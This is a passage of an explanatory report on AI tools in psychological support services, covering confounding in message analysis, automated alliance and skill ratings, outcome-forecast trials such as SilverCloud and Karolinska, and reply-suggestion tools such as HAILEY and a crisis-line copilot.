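A simple comparison of reply rates can be very misleading. In an invented example, a service sends 100 personal messages and 100 generic ones. Engaged clients reply to 80% of messages of either kind and disengaged clients to 20%, so the wording makes no difference. But supporters find it easier to write personally to engaged clients, who have given them something to write about, so the personal messages get more replies.

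| | Personal messages sent | Replies | Generic messages sent | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged clients | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Disengaged clients | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All clients | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

The bottom row shows a reply rate of 68% for personal messages and 32% for generic ones. This comparison is confounded, meaning that a third factor, the client's engagement, affects both the message and the reply. A manager who saw only that row would conclude that personal messages more than double the reply rate, and might tell supporters to rewrite every message.

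Comparing engaged clients only with other engaged clients removes the false effect. Chikersal and colleagues similarly divided messages by the client's situation. But this works only for factors the platform records, which don't include a client's new job or a friend persuading them to try the programme again.

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, 2020) distinguishes two sources of confounding on a counselling platform, assignment and interaction. Some counsellors may be assigned easier clients, for example because of the shifts they work. Within a conversation, the client's behaviour also shapes the counsellor's, so a counsellor may sound warmer because the client is already feeling better.

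Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues analysed 2,974 recorded sessions between 48 therapists and 610 clients at a university counselling centre. Therapists who generally used more open questions and reflections had clients who improved more. But when a therapist used more of them with one client than with another, the first client did not improve more than the second. This gives some support to training therapists in these skills, but none to an on-screen message telling a therapist to ask a particular client more open questions.

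Therapists' machine-rated empathy had no significant association with improvement. Therapists also tended to get lower empathy scores with clients whose symptoms were worse at the start. If a service ranked its staff by empathy score, those who took on the most severely distressed clients could come out lowest. (Several of the researchers own shares in Lyssn, a company that sells software for rating sessions, though these are not results that would help to sell it.)

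A service can avoid confounding by choosing messages at random. Suppose it wants to know whether mentioning a client's journal entry brings clients back to the programme. Whenever a client has written an entry, the software randomly prompts the supporter either to mention it or to leave it out, and to keep the rest of the message the same. Engaged clients are then split roughly equally between the two groups, and so are clients with new jobs or persuasive friends. In the invented example, about 50 engaged and 50 disengaged clients would receive each kind of message, and each kind would get about 50 replies.

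Supporters must be free to refuse the randomly assigned version of a message, for example when the client's journal entry is about a death. The analysis should still count that message in the group it was assigned to, because otherwise the supporters' choices would reintroduce confounding. Both versions also have to be acceptable care, so a service could randomise how a message opens but not whether anyone follows up on a mention of suicide.

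These experiments need a lot of messages. If half of clients normally return within a week, a service would need roughly 1,600 messages of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%, and more if the same clients appear repeatedly. A supporter who wrote to 30 clients every week would take about two years to send both sets, so supporters can rarely find out what works from their own clients alone. A large platform could find out in weeks. For outcomes that change more slowly, such as symptoms, it would be better to assign each client to one style of message for the whole course, since a client's mood in week five may be partly due to a message in week two.

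### Measuring alliance, ruptures and skill

Word counts are a poor measure of the relationship between client and helper, known as the alliance, so researchers have tried to estimate it from whole conversations. Goldberg, Flemotomos and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and natural language processing in psychotherapy research*, trained software on 1,235 recorded sessions to predict clients' ratings of the alliance from the words alone. A more recent framework, *CARE* (2026), uses large language models to assess how the client perceives the alliance. The client's view is the right one to estimate, since helpers already have their own opinion of the relationship.

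*Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* points out that earlier systems typically relied on clean transcripts, which many real services don't have. Guided iCBT also provides much less text. A therapy session contains thousands of words from both people, while a supporter may send 191 words a week, the average in the SilverCloud study, and get no reply. A measure that works on sessions may therefore have too little text to analyze.

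Other researchers look for ruptures, moments when the alliance is strained, for example because the client feels criticised or stops agreeing with the goals. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures* (2026) notes that therapists regard ruptures as inevitable, and as opportunities for change if handled well. A count of ruptures is therefore a poor measure of a helper's mistakes, and a low count may just mean that clients are afraid to object.

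The best detection figures come from artificial conversations. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026), simulated clients had a hidden alliance state, and software tried to detect when the alliance broke down. Over 228 sessions, it caught 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns. It also raised 29 false alarms in 5,635 opportunities, which would make about one alarm in six false. The simulator's own rules defined what counted as a rupture, so the figures show that the system works as designed but not that it would detect a real client quietly losing faith.

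*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Psychology*, a systematic review, describes a 2021 study of real sessions by Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, who tested whether the topics discussed in 873 sessions with 58 clients could help to identify ruptures. Even a perfect detector would leave therapists unsure how much to worry about the ruptures it found, because few studies have measured ruptures directly and compared them with outcomes. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) searched for such studies in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* and found only four publications that met their criteria.

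Skill is probably easier to assess than the relationship, because treatment manuals set out what a therapist should do. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) tested language models that read transcripts of long, real sessions, rate how faithfully the therapist followed the treatment and write supervisor-style feedback. Ratings were better when the model had to find evidence in the transcript before scoring. Seeing that evidence also makes it easier for the therapist to check the feedback and disagree. On recordings from a separate randomised trial, the system reliably distinguished CBT sessions from other kinds.

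Mental health experts who read the feedback thought therapists could act on it, but feedback that looks sensible to an expert may not change what therapists do. It is also much easier to tell CBT from another treatment than to tell a good CBT session from a mediocre one.

### Giving the feedback to therapists

In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) gave automated feedback to working therapists. Nine therapists in English NHS services each had 32 hours of training over ten weeks. Software analysed recorded sessions and predicted whether the client was likely to improve. The therapists used these predictions to identify skills they were weak in, and practised them away from clients.

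The therapists' skills improved significantly, and they found the programme more acceptable and credible over time. The researchers compared the 79 clients the therapists saw during the training with the 97 they had seen in the ten weeks before. The share of clients who reliably improved rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety, but neither change was statistically significant. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the therapists gained from the software or from the 32 hours of practice and supervision.

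The clients were less enthusiastic, and relatively few agreed to let the software assess their sessions. Many had concerns about AI and about trusting the system, according to the Health Research Authority's *Automated Feedback on Psychological Therapies*. If the clients who refuse are the ones who find trust difficult, therapists will get the least feedback about the relationships where they most need it. The team plans a larger randomised trial.

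*Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a commercial platform from Eleos Health at a community clinic in Missouri. The platform transcribes and summarises each session, gives the therapist feedback on their use of evidence-based techniques, displays the client's questionnaire scores and drafts the progress note. The trial compared 23 adults whose therapists used the platform with 24 who had the clinic's usual treatment, over the first two months of face-to-face CBT.

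Clients in the platform group attended an average of 5.24 sessions, against 3.14 in the other group. Their depression scores fell by 34%, compared with 20% in the other group, and their anxiety scores fell by 29%, compared with 8%. Therapists using the platform also submitted their notes 55 hours sooner. Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues conclude that the platform made therapy more effective.

The paper's figures don't establish this. Only 32 of the 47 clients, 16 in each group, provided data on their symptoms. The large effect sizes describe change within the platform group, and people who start therapy often improve. The difference between the two groups' change over time was not significant for depression or anxiety. After two months, the groups' average depression scores were 6.00 and 6.70 on a 27-point scale.

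The trial's design leaves other explanations open. Therapists could choose which group to join, so those who volunteered for the platform may have been keener or better organised from the start. Clients in the platform group also had more sessions, which might account for any extra improvement. Even if the platform did bring them back more often, feedback on technique may not have been the reason. One therapist said that quicker notes left more time to engage with the client, and the trial can't separate this effect from that of the feedback because every therapist in the platform group had both. Eleos Health also employed some of the researchers, which is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the trial.

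Therapists who regularly see AI ratings of their sessions may learn to raise their scores without doing better CBT. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* describes the plan for Project AFFECT, in which Lyssn and the University of Pennsylvania developed software that rates CBT sessions for therapists and their supervisors. CenterWatch's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT* lists the trial as completed. One of the trial's eight primary outcomes is therapists' skill as rated by AI from sessions recorded on Lyssn's platform, according to Syfrah's copy of its registry entry. Human raters who don't know which therapists had feedback should score a sample of the same sessions to check whether higher AI ratings reflect better CBT.

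### What can go wrong in use

Similar problems arise in ordinary services when staff work toward a numerical target. If a service rewards supporters for getting replies from clients, they can get more by ending each message with an easy question, or by dropping an uncomfortable subject that a client has been avoiding. This will raise the reply rate but may not help the clients.

Reply rates can also make some of the best outcomes look like failures. One supporter in the interviews imagined a client messaging to say they were signing off because they felt better. A system that counted replies would record that client's later silence as a loss. A service can guard against this by showing reply rates next to finished exercises and symptom scores, and by checking every few months whether clients of the supporters who get the most replies are still improving. If they aren't, the service should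 stop showing the reply rate.

Feedback can also make supporters sound alike. Chikersal and colleagues suggest that the message editor could highlight words associated with good outcomes while the supporter writes. They say this should help supporters personalise their messages, not automate them. But a supporter with only 15 minutes will be tempted to add highlighted words such as "we" and "well done" without personalising the message.

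The words may have been associated with better outcomes because attentive supporters tend to use them, in which case adding the words without the attention would achieve nothing. It might even harm clients who already wonder whether a real person is writing, because they would see the same warm phrases every week. Feedback about the client is harder to act on without paying attention. If the software shows that a client has mentioned her mother in three exercises and no message has responded to it, the supporter still has to think of something to say.

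The most serious risk for supporters is that feedback will be used for surveillance. A system that can show a supporter how last week's messages went can usually show the supporter's manager too. The plan for Project AFFECT describes a single platform with tools for training, supervision and quality assurance. Lyssn's review of its work in 2025 promotes AI for coaching and staff support, but also for compliance, monitoring and showing agencies how the quality of practice affects their funding.

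Letting managers see some of this information could help them find therapists who are harming patients. According to the Health Research Authority's summary of the NHS study, the least effective therapists can make their patients' problems worse. But supporters who expect a manager to read every score have an incentive to avoid difficult clients and to write messages that score well with the software. They may also stop bringing their worst messages to supervision, where they would learn the most from them. And the scores are often too noisy or confounded for managers to judge anyone fairly by them.

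A service could keep the two uses apart by showing individual feedback only to the supporter, who decides what to take to supervision, and giving managers only team-wide figures. If managers need to investigate a possible danger to clients, they should read the messages and talk to the supporter instead of relying on a score. The service should write these rules down before it collects any data, because supporters are unlikely to trust rules introduced after managers have already ranked them.

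## Warning helpers when a client may not improve

Feedback-informed therapy aims to warn helpers that treatment is going badly while there is still time to change it. Clients regularly fill in a short symptom questionnaire, and software compares their progress with the usual progress of similar clients. If a client is falling behind, the software alerts the helper, who looks for the reason and decides whether to change the treatment.

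Helpers need the alert partly because they tend to be too optimistic. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which therapists were poor at predicting their clients' outcomes, especially failures.

### Comparing clients with the expected course

In the traditional method, the expected course depends on the client's first score. Suppose past clients who started at 18 on the PHQ-9 typically scored 13 by their fourth review, and those still above 17 rarely ended treatment much better. A new client who starts at 18 and has the same score at the fourth review would trigger an alert. Researchers call such clients "not on track".

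Researchers have tested this approach in more than 40 randomised trials, and the average benefit is small. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes two recent meta-analyses as the most comprehensive. They found that feedback improved outcomes by 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations overall, and by 0.17 to 0.29 for clients who were not on track. The larger benefit for these clients makes sense, because a therapist whose client is doing well will mostly carry on as before.

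A small benefit can be worthwhile if it costs little. Lutz and colleagues describe a trial of 2,233 people in the English talking therapy programme, in which feedback helped about 8% more clients to improve reliably. Feedback added about £15 to the cost of each case, though this difference could be due to chance.

Results also varied widely around the average. Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, point out that about 40% of the effects in one of the meta-analyses were nil or negative, even before allowing for unpublished trials with disappointing results. Almost all the trials took place in face-to-face therapy, where a therapist can ask about an alert straight away, unlike a supporter who writes to clients.

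### The SilverCloud forecast

The traditional method sets the expected course at the start and does not revise it as new scores arrive. Machine learning can revise it, and guided iCBT produces plenty of scores to learn from. The Project Talia researchers considered several uses of AI on the SilverCloud platform, including a model that suggested which module to recommend next. They chose to forecast whether each client would reliably improve by the end of treatment.

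They trained one model for depression and another for anxiety on the records of 46,313 clients, according to Thieme and colleagues. *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* (Prasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) gives the technical details and reports 45,876 clients. Both models are recurrent neural networks, a kind of machine learning suited to sequences. The network processes a client's scores one at a time and updates an internal summary after each, so it can make different forecasts for a client whose scores ran 18, 17, 12 and one whose scores ran 18, 11, 12, even though both started and finished at the same point.

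The models use only the total scores. Adding counts of 1,133 kinds of activity on the platform, such as opening a page or completing a tool, raised accuracy for depression only from 83.75% to 83.90%. A model that used activity alone was right 71% of the time, which is worse than predicting that nobody will improve. That prediction would be right about 74% of the time, since only about 26% of clients reliably improved on the PHQ-9. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the scores already reflect any good the activity did. A service can therefore make the forecast without analysing what its clients read or write.

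The models become more accurate as a client completes more questionnaires. After three sets, usually within six weeks, they are right 87.77% of the time for depression and 87.37% for anxiety. Across all time points, they did about as well on data from other services in Britain and the United States as on SilverCloud's original data.

These figures probably overstate the forecasts' accuracy somewhat. They combine predictions made at the third questionnaire with later ones, which are easier because they look less far ahead. Prasad and colleagues also counted the last score as the outcome when a client stopped filling in questionnaires early, which they acknowledge may distort the results. If a client stopped after the third questionnaire, the data used for the forecast already included the outcome.

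Almost 60% of clients would also never get a forecast, because they drop out, finish or change programme before the third questionnaire. The tool therefore can't help supporters with clients who leave in the first two or three weeks.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

The model estimates the probability that a client will improve, and the designers choose how high it must be for the software to predict improvement. A low threshold gives more false reassurance, where the supporter expects improvement but the client doesn't improve, while a high threshold gives more false warnings, where the client improves although the software predicted otherwise.

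The clinicians on the project thought false reassurance was worse than a false warning, because a client who needed extra help might not get it. After a false warning, the supporter would pay closer attention to a client who was going to improve anyway. This could waste time or move the client to more intensive treatment than they needed, but the client would still get better. The clinicians also said they would work harder after any negative forecast, whether or not it was right.

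The team therefore set the specificity at 95%, which means that 95 of every 100 clients who will not improve correctly get a negative forecast. This lowers the sensitivity for depression to 66.1%, so the model predicts improvement for only about two-thirds of the clients who will improve.

Neither paper gives caseload figures, so these are calculated from the percentages. A sensitivity of 66.1%, a specificity of 95% and an accuracy of 87.77% are consistent with about 25 clients in 100 improving, which is close to the 26% in the data. The model would then correctly identify about 17 of the 25 clients who improve and about 71 of the 75 who don't. The second column assumes a more successful service, where 50 clients in 100 improve, and the same sensitivity and specificity.

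| Out of 100 clients | If 25 improve | If 50 improve |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted to improve | 17 | 33 |
| Wrongly predicted not to improve (false warning) | 8 | 17 |
| Correctly predicted not to improve | 71 | 47 |
| Wrongly predicted to improve (false reassurance) | 4 | 3 |
| All negative forecasts (rounded separately) | 80 | 64 |

Even with 95% specificity, nearly one in five positive forecasts is wrong in the first service. Few of its clients improve, so the 4 mistakes are a large share of the 20 or so positive forecasts. In the second service, only about 7% of positive forecasts are wrong, but about a quarter of negative forecasts are, compared with roughly a tenth in the first.

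If a supporter in each service had 20 clients with forecasts, the first supporter would see 16 negative forecasts. Most of them would be right, so the picture would be discouraging but fairly accurate. The second would see 13 negative forecasts and 7 positive ones, although 10 clients were going to improve, so this supporter would look less successful than they were. If each negative forecast led to 15 minutes of extra work, this would take four hours in the first service and a little over three in the second. In the second service, about a quarter of that time would go to clients who would have improved anyway.

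The real tool also has an "unsure" category, so not every client gets a positive or negative forecast. It makes no depression forecast for clients whose depression is mild at the start. Among clients with more severe depression, the model correctly predicts improvement for only about 52% of those who improve, at the same specificity. If 50 of every 100 such clients improved, about 24 would be flagged by false warnings instead of 17.

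### Showing the forecast to supporters

Before building the tool, Thieme and colleagues held 13 one-hour design sessions by video, each with one supporter from the Berkshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust. They showed the supporters five mock-ups of how the forecast might look. Seven of the supporters had also taken part in the project's earlier interviews.

| Mock-up | What it showed | How supporters reacted |
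|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A dial running from a red "no" to a green "yes", with a percentage | Quick to understand, but the red "no" could feel like an alarm |
| Table of outcomes | Words such as "likely" for several outcomes, including recovery and deterioration | Vague labels and too much to read |
| Bar with a label | A small bar in three regions, with an arrow and a few words | The best received, because it was clear, neutral and quick |
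| Comparison with others | The client's forecast beside those of similar clients | Helpful background for some, but a source of competition for others |
| Caseload dashboard | A percentage for every client on the supporter's list | Useful to some supervisors, but potentially discouraging |

The supporters mostly liked the idea of a forecast. A positive one would reassure them that the treatment was working, and a negative one would prompt them to phone the client, look for obstacles or raise the case in supervision sooner. But most also worried that negative forecasts would reflect on their competence. One imagined thinking "What's the point?" and leaving the problem for supervision instead of finding out what was wrong. Another thought it would be demotivating to log in every day to a list of clients who were unlikely to improve.

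This fear of demoralisation shaped much of the final design. SilverCloud's designers kept the bar and label but divided the bar into five boxes, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", in shades from grey to green with no red. They put the forecast on each client's own page and dropped the dashboard and the comparison with other clients. They also decided not to show forecasts for clients who start below the clinical cut-off. A client who starts at 7 on the PHQ-9 would have to fall to 1 to count as reliably improved, so the forecast would nearly always be negative even if the client was doing well.

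Keeping forecasts off the dashboard also makes it harder to judge staff by them. Some team leaders had wanted to use forecasts this way, because recovery rates arrive too late for them to help a struggling supporter. This use calls for care because, as the arithmetic above shows, forecasts can considerably understate a supporter's success.

The supporters also feared that they would over-rely on forecasts, accepting them without checking them against what they knew of the client. One said they would trust an accurate prediction over their own intuition unless they had a very good reason not to. Another thought the pace of the job would lead people to take shortcuts. The risk seemed greatest for trainees, who have less judgement of their own to weigh against a forecast.

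In response, the designers placed the forecast near the graph of the client's scores, so supporters would see it in context, and added a general explanation of what it meant. They moved the percentages into a drop-down menu, partly because one supporter expected to get "hung up" on the difference between 95% and 98%. This saves time but may not reduce over-reliance much, since a supporter can accept "very likely" as uncritically as a number.

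The designers also chose not to have the tool recommend any action. The supporter would have to work out why the client was struggling, so they would keep using their own judgement and a wrong forecast would do less harm. But a supporter may not know what to do next. One supporter said that a 63% chance of improvement "doesn't tell me what I need to do".

Their remaining fear was that clients with good forecasts would get less care. A supporter might shorten the reviews, or stop asking whether the client could manage without further help. Some supporters saw this as an advantage because it would free time for people who needed it more. The high threshold for positive forecasts limits how many clients could lose help by mistake, but the screen can do little more. Thieme and colleagues mainly suggest training, supervision and continued monitoring to prevent this loss of care.

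### A trial of the finished tool

The same trust hosted a randomised trial of the tool in 2022. Hisler and colleagues gave it to 26 supporters and compared them with 25 who worked as usual. The first group had training in how to interpret the tool, including what to do when there was no forecast, and were told not to share forecasts with clients. The main analysis covers the 1,034 clients who qualified for a forecast, not the 2,394 mentioned in the abstract.

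Clients whose supporters had the tool improved no more than the others on either depression or anxiety. On average, they visited about 11 more pages of the programme and used 0.5 more of its tools, but they did not spend significantly more time on it. The differences in pages and tools were small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers then looked separately at clients who were not on track, meaning those with a negative forecast for depression, anxiety or both. They made up about 63% of those who qualified. Among them, clients whose supporters had the tool were an estimated 5% more likely to improve reliably on the PHQ-9. This fits the earlier research on who benefits from feedback. But the analysis was exploratory, and the other three symptom measures, including the average change in PHQ-9 scores, showed no such benefit. The result is a reason to run a trial designed for these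 clients, but it is not yet good evidence that the tool helps them.

Several things might explain the disappointing overall result. Hisler and colleagues suggest that a short written review every two weeks gives supporters little opportunity to act on a forecast. The review also comes after many clients have left. And the software calculates the forecast from scores that both groups could already see, so it gives supporters no new information about the client. A supporter who notices that a client's score has hardly moved in six weeks may already realize, without a forecast, that the client is struggling.

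After 12 weeks, the supporters' answers were more reassuring about the fears raised in the design sessions. On average, they were neutral on whether negative forecasts were demotivating and disagreed that such forecasts meant they could do nothing. They tended to disagree that they would reduce support for clients with good forecasts, and about half said they spent more time reviewing difficult cases. Clients with good forecasts visited more pages when their supporter had the tool, which is slight independent evidence that supporters did not reduce these clients' care.

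However, supporters may be reluctant to admit giving some clients less attention, and those who volunteered for the trial may have liked the idea from the start. About 90% of them were experienced, so the trial provides little evidence about over-reliance among trainees.

All the researchers worked for SilverCloud or its parent company, Amwell, during the study, and the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *A deep learning probability model to deliver feedback-informed, internet-delivered psychotherapy*, lists SilverCloud Health as the funder. The researchers had reason to hope the tool would work, which makes the overall result easier to trust than the favourable subgroup result.

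### Adding guidance to the warning

If a forecast alone makes too little difference, the service could also help the therapist respond to it. The Trier Treatment Navigator, a system for face-to-face therapy at the University of Trier's outpatient clinic in Germany, does this partly through advice given before treatment. It finds past clients who resemble the new one and recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions. The therapist might focus on solving the client's problems, on their motivation, or on a mix of the two.

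During treatment, the system compares the client's symptoms with the expected course. After the first four sessions, it also sets a limit above which a poor outcome becomes more likely, and warns the therapist if the client's symptoms exceed it. Every five sessions, further questionnaires help to identify problems, for example with the therapeutic alliance, the client's motivation or their support from other people. The therapist can click on a warning to open worksheets and videos about that problem, and can also practise responding to actors who play clients in difficult situations.

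The clinic tested the system in a randomised trial with 538 clients. Each therapist had the system for some clients and not for others, so differences in skill between therapists could not explain the result. The later review by Lutz and colleagues reports that clients did better by about 0.3 standard deviations when therapists followed the recommended strategy. *Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy*, the trial paper, also reports in its abstract that feedback with problem-solving tools did not improve outcomes on average, which the review leaves out.

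The figure of 0.3 is weaker evidence than it looks because, although the trial assigned access to the system at random, therapists chose whether to follow its advice and may have done so more often with clients who were easier to treat. The trial also found that feedback was more strongly linked to good outcomes when therapists considered it useful. This may be because therapists have to believe in the system to use it well, or because they rate feedback as useful when their clients are getting better.

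The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm has taken a firmer approach in guided iCBT. Its trial, which Bjurner and colleagues describe, enrolled 401 people with depression, social anxiety or panic disorder for a 12-week course. The software predicts each client's final symptom score every night, using a model trained on more than 6,000 earlier clients. It then shows the therapist one of four colours, and the therapist's manual says what to do for each:

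- Green means that treatment will probably succeed. The therapist should spend about 10 minutes a week on the client and keep replies brief.
- Yellow means that the forecast is too uncertain. The therapist carries on as usual, with about 15 minutes a week.
- Light red means that treatment will probably fail. The therapist sends a questionnaire about possible obstacles and suggests changes. If there is no obvious problem, the therapist can wait, but must change something if the client is still light red a week or two later.
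- Dark red means that treatment will very probably fail. The therapist telephones the client as soon as possible, goes through a list of possible difficulties, and agrees an adapted plan with the client and the supervisor.

Therapists can overrule a client's colour rating if they consult their supervisor and record why. When they call a client rated dark red, they describe the call as a routine check and do not mention the forecast or the symptom scores, to avoid influencing the client's answers to later questionnaires.

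All clients are yellow for the first two weeks, and none are after the sixth. The designers calibrated the colours so that about half of forecasts would be green and half red, in line with past outcomes. This gives therapists fewer warnings than the SilverCloud threshold would, but more false reassurance. In tests on past clients, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for treatments that worked and for treatments that failed) was about 74%. Its mistakes have more direct consequences than SilverCloud's because, under the manual, a client who is wrongly green gets less of the therapist's time, which is the reduction in care that the English supporters feared.

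The Karolinska trial was unusually well protected against bias from enthusiasm about the tool, because neither the clients, the therapists nor the outcome assessors knew who was in which group. In the SilverCloud trial, supporters knew whether they had the tool, which alone could have changed how hard they worked. The Karolinska researchers told the comparison therapists that they were testing a more intensive kind of supervision, so both groups believed they were trying something new. The therapists were mostly psychology students and interns with little experience of iCBT, which makes the trial a better test of how beginners use forecasts.

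The main comparison is between clients at risk in the two groups. The software also makes forecasts for clients in the comparison group, but their therapists never see those forecasts. The researchers planned for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, based on the 0.59 found in an earlier trial that adapted online treatment for people with insomnia. If the true effect is closer to the 0.17 to 0.29 found for feedback in general, a trial with about 200 clients at risk could easily miss it.

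A web search found no published results. Karolinska Institute's *Evaluating Clinical Routines for ICBT*, a copy of the registry entry from February 2026, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting and gives no outcomes. A clear benefit for clients at risk would strengthen the case for requiring a response to each warning, although the SilverCloud and Karolinska trials differ too much to compare directly. A service would also need to know how the green clients did before telling its supporters to spend less time on anyone.

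## Helping people write and practise supportive messages

A helper who learns that a client is struggling still has to work out what to say. AI can suggest phrases while the helper is writing to a real client. It can also provide a simulated client to practise with beforehand, and comment on each of the helper's replies. Practice should help the helper write better messages later without the software, while suggestions may improve only the message being written.

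### How HAILEY suggests changes

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, describe HAILEY, an early system for suggesting phrases. They designed it for TalkLife, a platform where people post about their problems and other members reply. Most of these peers have no training, and many find it hard to know what to write.

The researchers define empathy as the ability to understand and relate to another person's emotions and experiences, and to communicate that understanding. A written reply shows only the communication, so they measured expressed empathy. A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, scored each reply from 0 to 6. Someone who cares a great deal but expresses it clumsily can therefore score low.

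Suppose somebody posts that their job is becoming more stressful every day, and a peer starts to reply, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the peer clicks the prompt offering help above the text box, HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The replacement acknowledges the stress instead of telling the person to stop feeling it. The added question is less clearly an improvement, since it is a form of advice and the person may have thought of it already.

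The peer can accept either suggestion with a click, edit it, ask for others or ignore them. The suggestions come from GPT-2, a small early language model that the researchers adapted using reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for edits that made a reply more empathic while keeping it fluent and relevant to the post.

### The TalkLife trial

In 2021, Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 TalkLife peers and asked each to reply to ten real posts. They randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 without it. Everyone first had a short lesson on empathy, so the trial measured what HAILEY's suggestions added to basic training. For safety, the peers worked outside TalkLife on a page that looked similar, and the researchers filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm.

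Replies written with HAILEY scored an average of 1.77 out of 6, against 1.48 without it, a rise of 19.6% but only 0.29 of a point. The benefit was larger among the 91 peers who said they had found the replies hard to write. Their average was 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, a rise of 38.9%. The other peers averaged 1.60 without it and 1.79 with it, so peers who struggled scored almost as high as the others when they used HAILEY. However, the researchers asked about difficulty only after the task, so HAILEY's suggestions could have affected the answers.

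Fifty other TalkLife users compared pairs of replies to the same posts. They judged the reply written with HAILEY's help more empathic in 46.9% of pairs and the unaided one in 37.4%, and rated the rest equal. This advantage is modest but more convincing than the automatic scores, because the researchers had trained HAILEY to raise scores on the empathy scale that the automatic scoring used.

The researchers could classify how 116 of the peers used HAILEY. About 16% consulted it for every post, 56% often, 6% once and 22% never. Most peers (65%) accepted suggestions by clicking on them, while 18% reworded the ideas and 17% used none. Only about 3% consulted HAILEY every time and always used what it offered, which the researchers take as a sign that peers did not rely on it too much. But the study took about 20 minutes on average, which is too short to show what habits peers would form.

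Peers who used HAILEY more also expressed more empathy, but this doesn't show that using it more would help everyone. Those who never consulted it had an average empathy score of 1.13, below the 1.48 of the comparison group, which also wrote without suggestions. The peers who never consulted HAILEY were therefore probably less skilled or less interested to begin with.

In a side experiment, 30 peers could ask for an empathy score instead of suggested wording. They found the score harder to act on, and human and automatic ratings differed on whether it helped.

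The trial is good early evidence that suggestions can change what untrained people write, but it did not measure whether the people seeking support felt understood or got better. Their posts dated from 2012 to 2020, and they did not rate the new replies. Each peer also wrote only one reply to each post, so the trial could not show how a conversation would have continued.

### Later tools for writing

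Newer language models can write a whole reply as easily as a phrase, so designers now have to decide how much of a reply a tool should write. *PeerPen* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a mock-up of Reddit. One button drafts a reply. Another suggests insertions and replacements in a reply the person has already written, with the old text struck through in red and the new text in green.

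Fifteen people familiar with online mental health communities used PeerPen to answer four or five posts each, then discussed it in interviews. Eight were mainly observers in these communities and said they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies. Several said they would be more willing to reply if they had the tool. One liked having a "launch pad" because she was scared of saying the wrong thing. If this willingness carried over to real use, the main benefit might be that fewer posts go unanswered.

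The order of work affected whether people felt the reply was their own. Those who wrote first and then asked the AI for improvements tended to describe a collaboration, while several who started from an AI draft felt like proofreaders. Some found that editing a draft into their own voice took more effort than starting from scratch. One participant worried that if the software wrote the reply, people would stop imagining how the other person felt.

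AI suggestions do not guarantee good replies. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), 12 trained peers chatted with a simulated client in distress and could see AI-generated replies and a graph of the client's emotions. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings and repeatedly pointed out missed signs of distress and premature advice. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the suggestions made these problems better or worse. Peers and clinicians also have somewhat different ideas of good support, which may explain some of the criticism.

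Other tools help with the thinking and leave the wording to the helper. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises a client's emails, maps the people in the client's life, and proposes explanations and next steps. In the study, 34 German counsellors used it for four weeks with 13 trained students who played clients. They opened the suggested next steps most often (190 times), followed by the possible explanations (178), though no panel dominated. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo and Raman, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that helps peers write wellness plans and find local services. Between five and ten peers use it at a large American behavioural health organisation.

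### Suggestions on a live crisis line

Since March 2025, counsellors on a WhatsApp crisis line in India have been able to ask an AI "copilot" for a draft reply, which they can send, edit or discard. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service introduced the copilot to more than 200 counsellors. The counsellors' edits show how they want an AI to word messages.

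The researchers examined 94,209 messages from the first seven months. They report a combined figure of 70.5% for messages where the counsellor either rejected the draft or sent it almost unchanged. These are opposite reactions, so the figure doesn't show how heavily counsellors relied on the copilot.

The remaining 27,778 messages contained substantial edits, which the researchers sorted with a language model. Counsellors removed a question in 55% of these messages, often because they wanted to build rapport before asking questions. They removed an expression of empathy in 33.5% and added one in only 7.5%. HAILEY's designers, by contrast, were helping untrained peers, who tended to express too little empathy when writing alone. A tool for trained supporters may therefore need to suggest shorter and more specific messages instead of warmer ones.

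Of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98% found the copilot helpful and 79% said it reduced their stress. One said it reminded them to express empathy when they were rushing. Another said it pointed out that a client's husband was absent from the story, which changed their view of the case. But 23% volunteered that its replies were repetitive, and others complained that it moved on to solutions before the client had opened up.

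Unlike the TalkLife trial, this service includes conversations about suicide and self-harm, and counsellors disagreed about using the copilot for them. About 20% said it helped most in these conversations, while 14% said it helped least. One newer counsellor preferred to concentrate on the client and write the reply unaided. The study shows that counsellors like the copilot, but Pham and colleagues did not measure client outcomes.

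### Practising on simulated clients

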